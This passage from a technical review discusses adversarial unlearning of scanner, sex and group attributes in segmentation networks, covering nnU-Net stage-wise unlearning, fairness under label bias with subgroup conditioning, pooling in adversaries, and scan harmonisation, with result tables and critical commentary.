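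They also found a practical way to handle an attribute that correlates with the label, which is to unlearn it on only a subset of the data. In one age experiment, the two datasets covered different age ranges with only ten years in common. Ordinary training gave average errors of 9.7 and 13.6 years. Unlearning the scanner on all the scans reduced these to 4.2 and 4.3, and unlearning it only on people in the shared age range reduced them to 3.9 and 4.0. When sex correlated strongly with age, unlearning sex on all the scans made training collapse, but unlearning it on a balanced subset worked. The task loss can still use every scan, so this approach discards no task labels, but it does need some examples in which attribute and label vary separately.

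### What passes through the skip connections

Preložnik and Špiclin (2026), in *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation*, measured scanner information throughout the encoder of nnU-Net, a version of U-Net that configures itself for each dataset. The encoder has six stages, with skip connections to the decoder. They attached a scanner classifier to every stage and chose which stages to unlearn. An unlearning step runs only after a stage's classifier has beaten chance by a set margin for many iterations in a row, much as Edwards and Storkey paused training when one side got too far ahead.

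The network learned from two scanners' data, so chance accuracy is 50%. Before unlearning, the classifiers were 99% to 100% accurate at every stage. The next table gives their accuracy afterwards.

| Stages unlearned | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 85% | 77% | 80% | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| 4 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 48% | 50% |
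| All six | 99% | 90% | 76% | 65% | 67% | 52% |

Unlearning the scanner in the three deepest stages still left it perfectly identifiable from the features of the first three, which pass directly to the decoder. Together with Dinsdale's result, this is strong evidence that an adversary deep in a U-Net does not prevent information about an attribute from reaching the output.

In the first row, the classifier at stage 4 was 98% accurate and the one at stage 3 only 80%. Stage 4 receives only the output of stage 3, so stage 3 must have held enough information about the scanner for 98% accuracy, but its own classifier did not extract all of it. The figures near 50% in the second row come from the same kind of classifier, so they may also understate how much scanner information is present.

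The task was to outline lesions in the brain's white matter. Preložnik and Špiclin used 40 scans for training and validation, then tested on scans from the same scanners and on three other collections. They compared ordinary nnU-Net, their version of Dinsdale's method and their multi-stage method, which applies unlearning at the three deepest stages. The table shows false lesions as a share of all predicted lesions. A predicted lesion counts as false if it has little or no overlap with a real one.

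| Test scans | Dice, ordinary | Dice, Dinsdale's method | Dice, multi-stage | False lesions, ordinary | False lesions, Dinsdale's method | False lesions, multi-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanners | 0.773 | 0.724 | 0.772 | 21% | 43% | 26% |
| MSSEG | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.635 | 28% | 71% | 38% |
| MSLJ | 0.523 | 0.501 | 0.574 | 15% | 49% | 27% |
| ISBI | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.674 | 15% | 44% | 20% |

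The multi-stage method raised Dice scores by about five to seven points on the new collections without lowering them on the familiar scanners. Compared with ordinary nnU-Net, it found more real lesions but also produced more false detections, despite the claim in the paper's discussion that it limits them.

Dinsdale's method did worse than ordinary training on all four sets. Preložnik and Špiclin found it unstable and hard to tune for this task. Lesions are small and vary a lot, and there were far fewer training scans than in Dinsdale's tissue experiments. A method that works for tissue may therefore not work here. The comparison may also favour a method tuned by its inventors.

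It is unclear why the multi-stage method helps. The scanner could still be identified perfectly from the first three stages, so the output layers had access to that information. Disturbing the deep features may have helped by making the network less specialised to 40 scans. Training the adversaries on randomly assigned scanner labels would test this. In the experiments that Preložnik and Špiclin used to choose their settings, unlearning three deep stages gave a Dice of 0.715, barely above the 0.712 from unlearning only the deepest. Dice fell to 0.633 when they unlearned every stage except the first.

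### When one group's labels are wrong

An adversary may be the wrong tool if the bias lies in the labels. If annotators draw outlines too tightly around women's faces, a network that recognises women can learn to do the same, and the test labels may contain the same mistake. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* by shrinking the face outlines for a chosen share of the women in 30,000 photographs. They kept the original outlines for a fair test.

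Two other datasets had different groups. In microscope images of cells, the researchers tinted half of the data and gave the tinted cells looser outlines. This is close to a Colored MNIST for segmentation, with colour tied to the position of a boundary instead of a class. In photographs of skin lesions, the groups were lighter and darker skin, and they used existing outlines from different annotators to strengthen the link between skin tone and drawing style.

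Their adversary tries to predict the group from the encoder's deepest features, averaged over all positions, and trains the encoder through a gradient reversal layer. They compared it with several alternatives. MMD and CORAL penalise differences between the groups' features, while the parity and equalized-odds penalties act on the predictions. Generalized cross-entropy and bootstrapping make training less sensitive to wrong labels without using group membership.

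The paper's own method, subgroup conditioning, keeps the group information. During training, each group has its own set of numbers that scale and shift the encoder's features. At test time, every image gets the numbers of the group with the more reliable outlines, so the network outlines everyone in that group's style. The table gives the mean IoU and the gap between the groups, in percentage points. For faces, half of the women had shrunken outlines in training.

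| Method | Faces, mean IoU | Faces, gap | Cells, gap | Skin, mean IoU | Skin, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 5.5 | 4.4 | 81.7% | 19.6 |
| Adversary | 92.4% | 6.7 | 3.7 | 80.3% | 13.9 |
| MMD | 92.8% | 6.3 | 3.9 | 80.0% | 13.0 |
| CORAL | 93.2% | 5.5 | 3.9 | 79.7% | 13.9 |
| Parity penalty | 93.0% | 5.6 | 3.4 | 79.6% | 13.6 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 93.0% | 5.7 | 3.6 | 79.8% | 13.9 |
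| Generalized cross-entropy | 92.3% | 6.6 | 3.9 | 80.0% | 14.6 |
| Bootstrapping | 92.8% | 5.8 | 3.7 | 80.2% | 14.7 |
| Subgroup conditioning | 96.8% | 0.5 | 3.6 | 85.8% | 6.7 |

On faces, the adversary made the gap slightly larger. When all the women had shrunken outlines, the adversary left the gap in Dice unchanged at 12.2 points. Subgroup conditioning reduced it to 3.1 points.

The adversary appears to help on skin images, but the two methods that don't use skin tone narrowed the gap almost as much, so the improvement is weak evidence that removing group information helped. The gap may also have narrowed partly because results on lighter skin got worse. If the mean weights both groups equally, IoU rose by about 1.5 points for darker skin and fell by about 4 for lighter skin. The scores also depend on which annotator's outline serves as the reference, since these images have no single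 correct outline.

For the cells, the adversary narrowed the gap in IoU from 4.4 to 3.7 points, but another table in the same paper shows the gap in Dice widening from 2.06 to 2.12.

Subgroup conditioning has an important advantage in this comparison because it uses information about which group has the better outlines, which an adversary lacks. Even if the adversary removed gender completely, the wrong outlines would still be in the training data, and the network might apply a compromise between the two drawing styles to everyone. The experiment shows that removing an attribute is a poor remedy for wrong labels, but it is weaker evidence about biases in which the labels are right.

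Testing against the biased labels would also have been misleading. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured with those outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the real gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. At 50%, subgroup conditioning nearly closed the real gap, but it appeared to make the gap slightly worse when tested against the biased outlines.

### What averaging can hide

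The adversary that Parikh and colleagues used may have failed partly because it received averages. Equal averages can hide differences between positions, just as they hid differences between people in the earlier cluster example. If a feature is 0.5 everywhere in photographs of men, but 0 at half the positions and 1 at the rest in photographs of women, its average is 0.5 for both groups. An adversary that receives only this average cannot distinguish the groups, but one that examines each position, as in Hoffman's method, would do so easily.

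Examining positions separately can also miss differences between scanners. Suppose one scanner makes a feature 1 in the top half of the image and 0 in the bottom half, and another scanner does the reverse. Each value is then equally common for both scanners, so an adversary that applies the same rule at every position, without information about location, can do no better than chance. It would need to compare the two halves. The scanner classifiers of Preložnik and Špiclin can do this because they shrink the feature map with convolutions and keep its layout until the last step.

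Averaging also helps detect a faint signal spread over the whole image. Suppose a scanner raises a feature by 0.1 everywhere and the noise at each position has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses one position would be right about 52% of the time. One that averages 32 by 32 positions with independent noise would be right about 95% of the time. An adversary for dense prediction should therefore probably combine local and global classifications, but none of these studies compares pooled and per-position adversaries on the same network.

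Where the adversary is attached matters as well as how it is designed. In a U-Net, the location of an edge depends heavily on the early, high-resolution features that skip connections carry to the decoder. An adversary that receives averages from the deepest layer does not directly test those features, which are the most likely to encode a tighter or looser outline. The poor result on faces is therefore fair evidence against this adversary, but weaker evidence against one attached near the output.

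### When the output is an image

In dense regression, the network predicts a number at every pixel instead of a class. One use is harmonisation, which converts a brain scan so that it looks as if it came from another scanner. *ImUnity* (2021) attaches a scanner classifier to the bottleneck of such a network and trains the encoder with the confusion loss. Dinsdale's bottleneck adversary failed because scanner information could bypass it through the skip connections. *ImUnity* leaves these connections out, but all the anatomical detail then has to pass through the bottleneck too.

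*Diffusion based multi-domain neuroimaging harmonization method with preservation of anatomical details* uses unlearning in a different kind of generator, a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps. A set of features guides the model towards the anatomy of the original scan, and the unlearning step removes scanner information from these features rather than from the finished image.

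Harmonisation is difficult to check because the correct output is the scan that the other machine would have produced, which is available only for people scanned on both machines. Dinsdale and colleagues chose not to generate images partly for this reason, since an invented or missing detail could affect later analyses without anyone noticing.

None of these studies tests depth estimation or object detection. Colour unlearning would be especially problematic for depth estimation, because colour can indicate distance. Distant objects look paler in fog, for example, so an encoder that discarded colour and brightness would also discard a useful depth cue.
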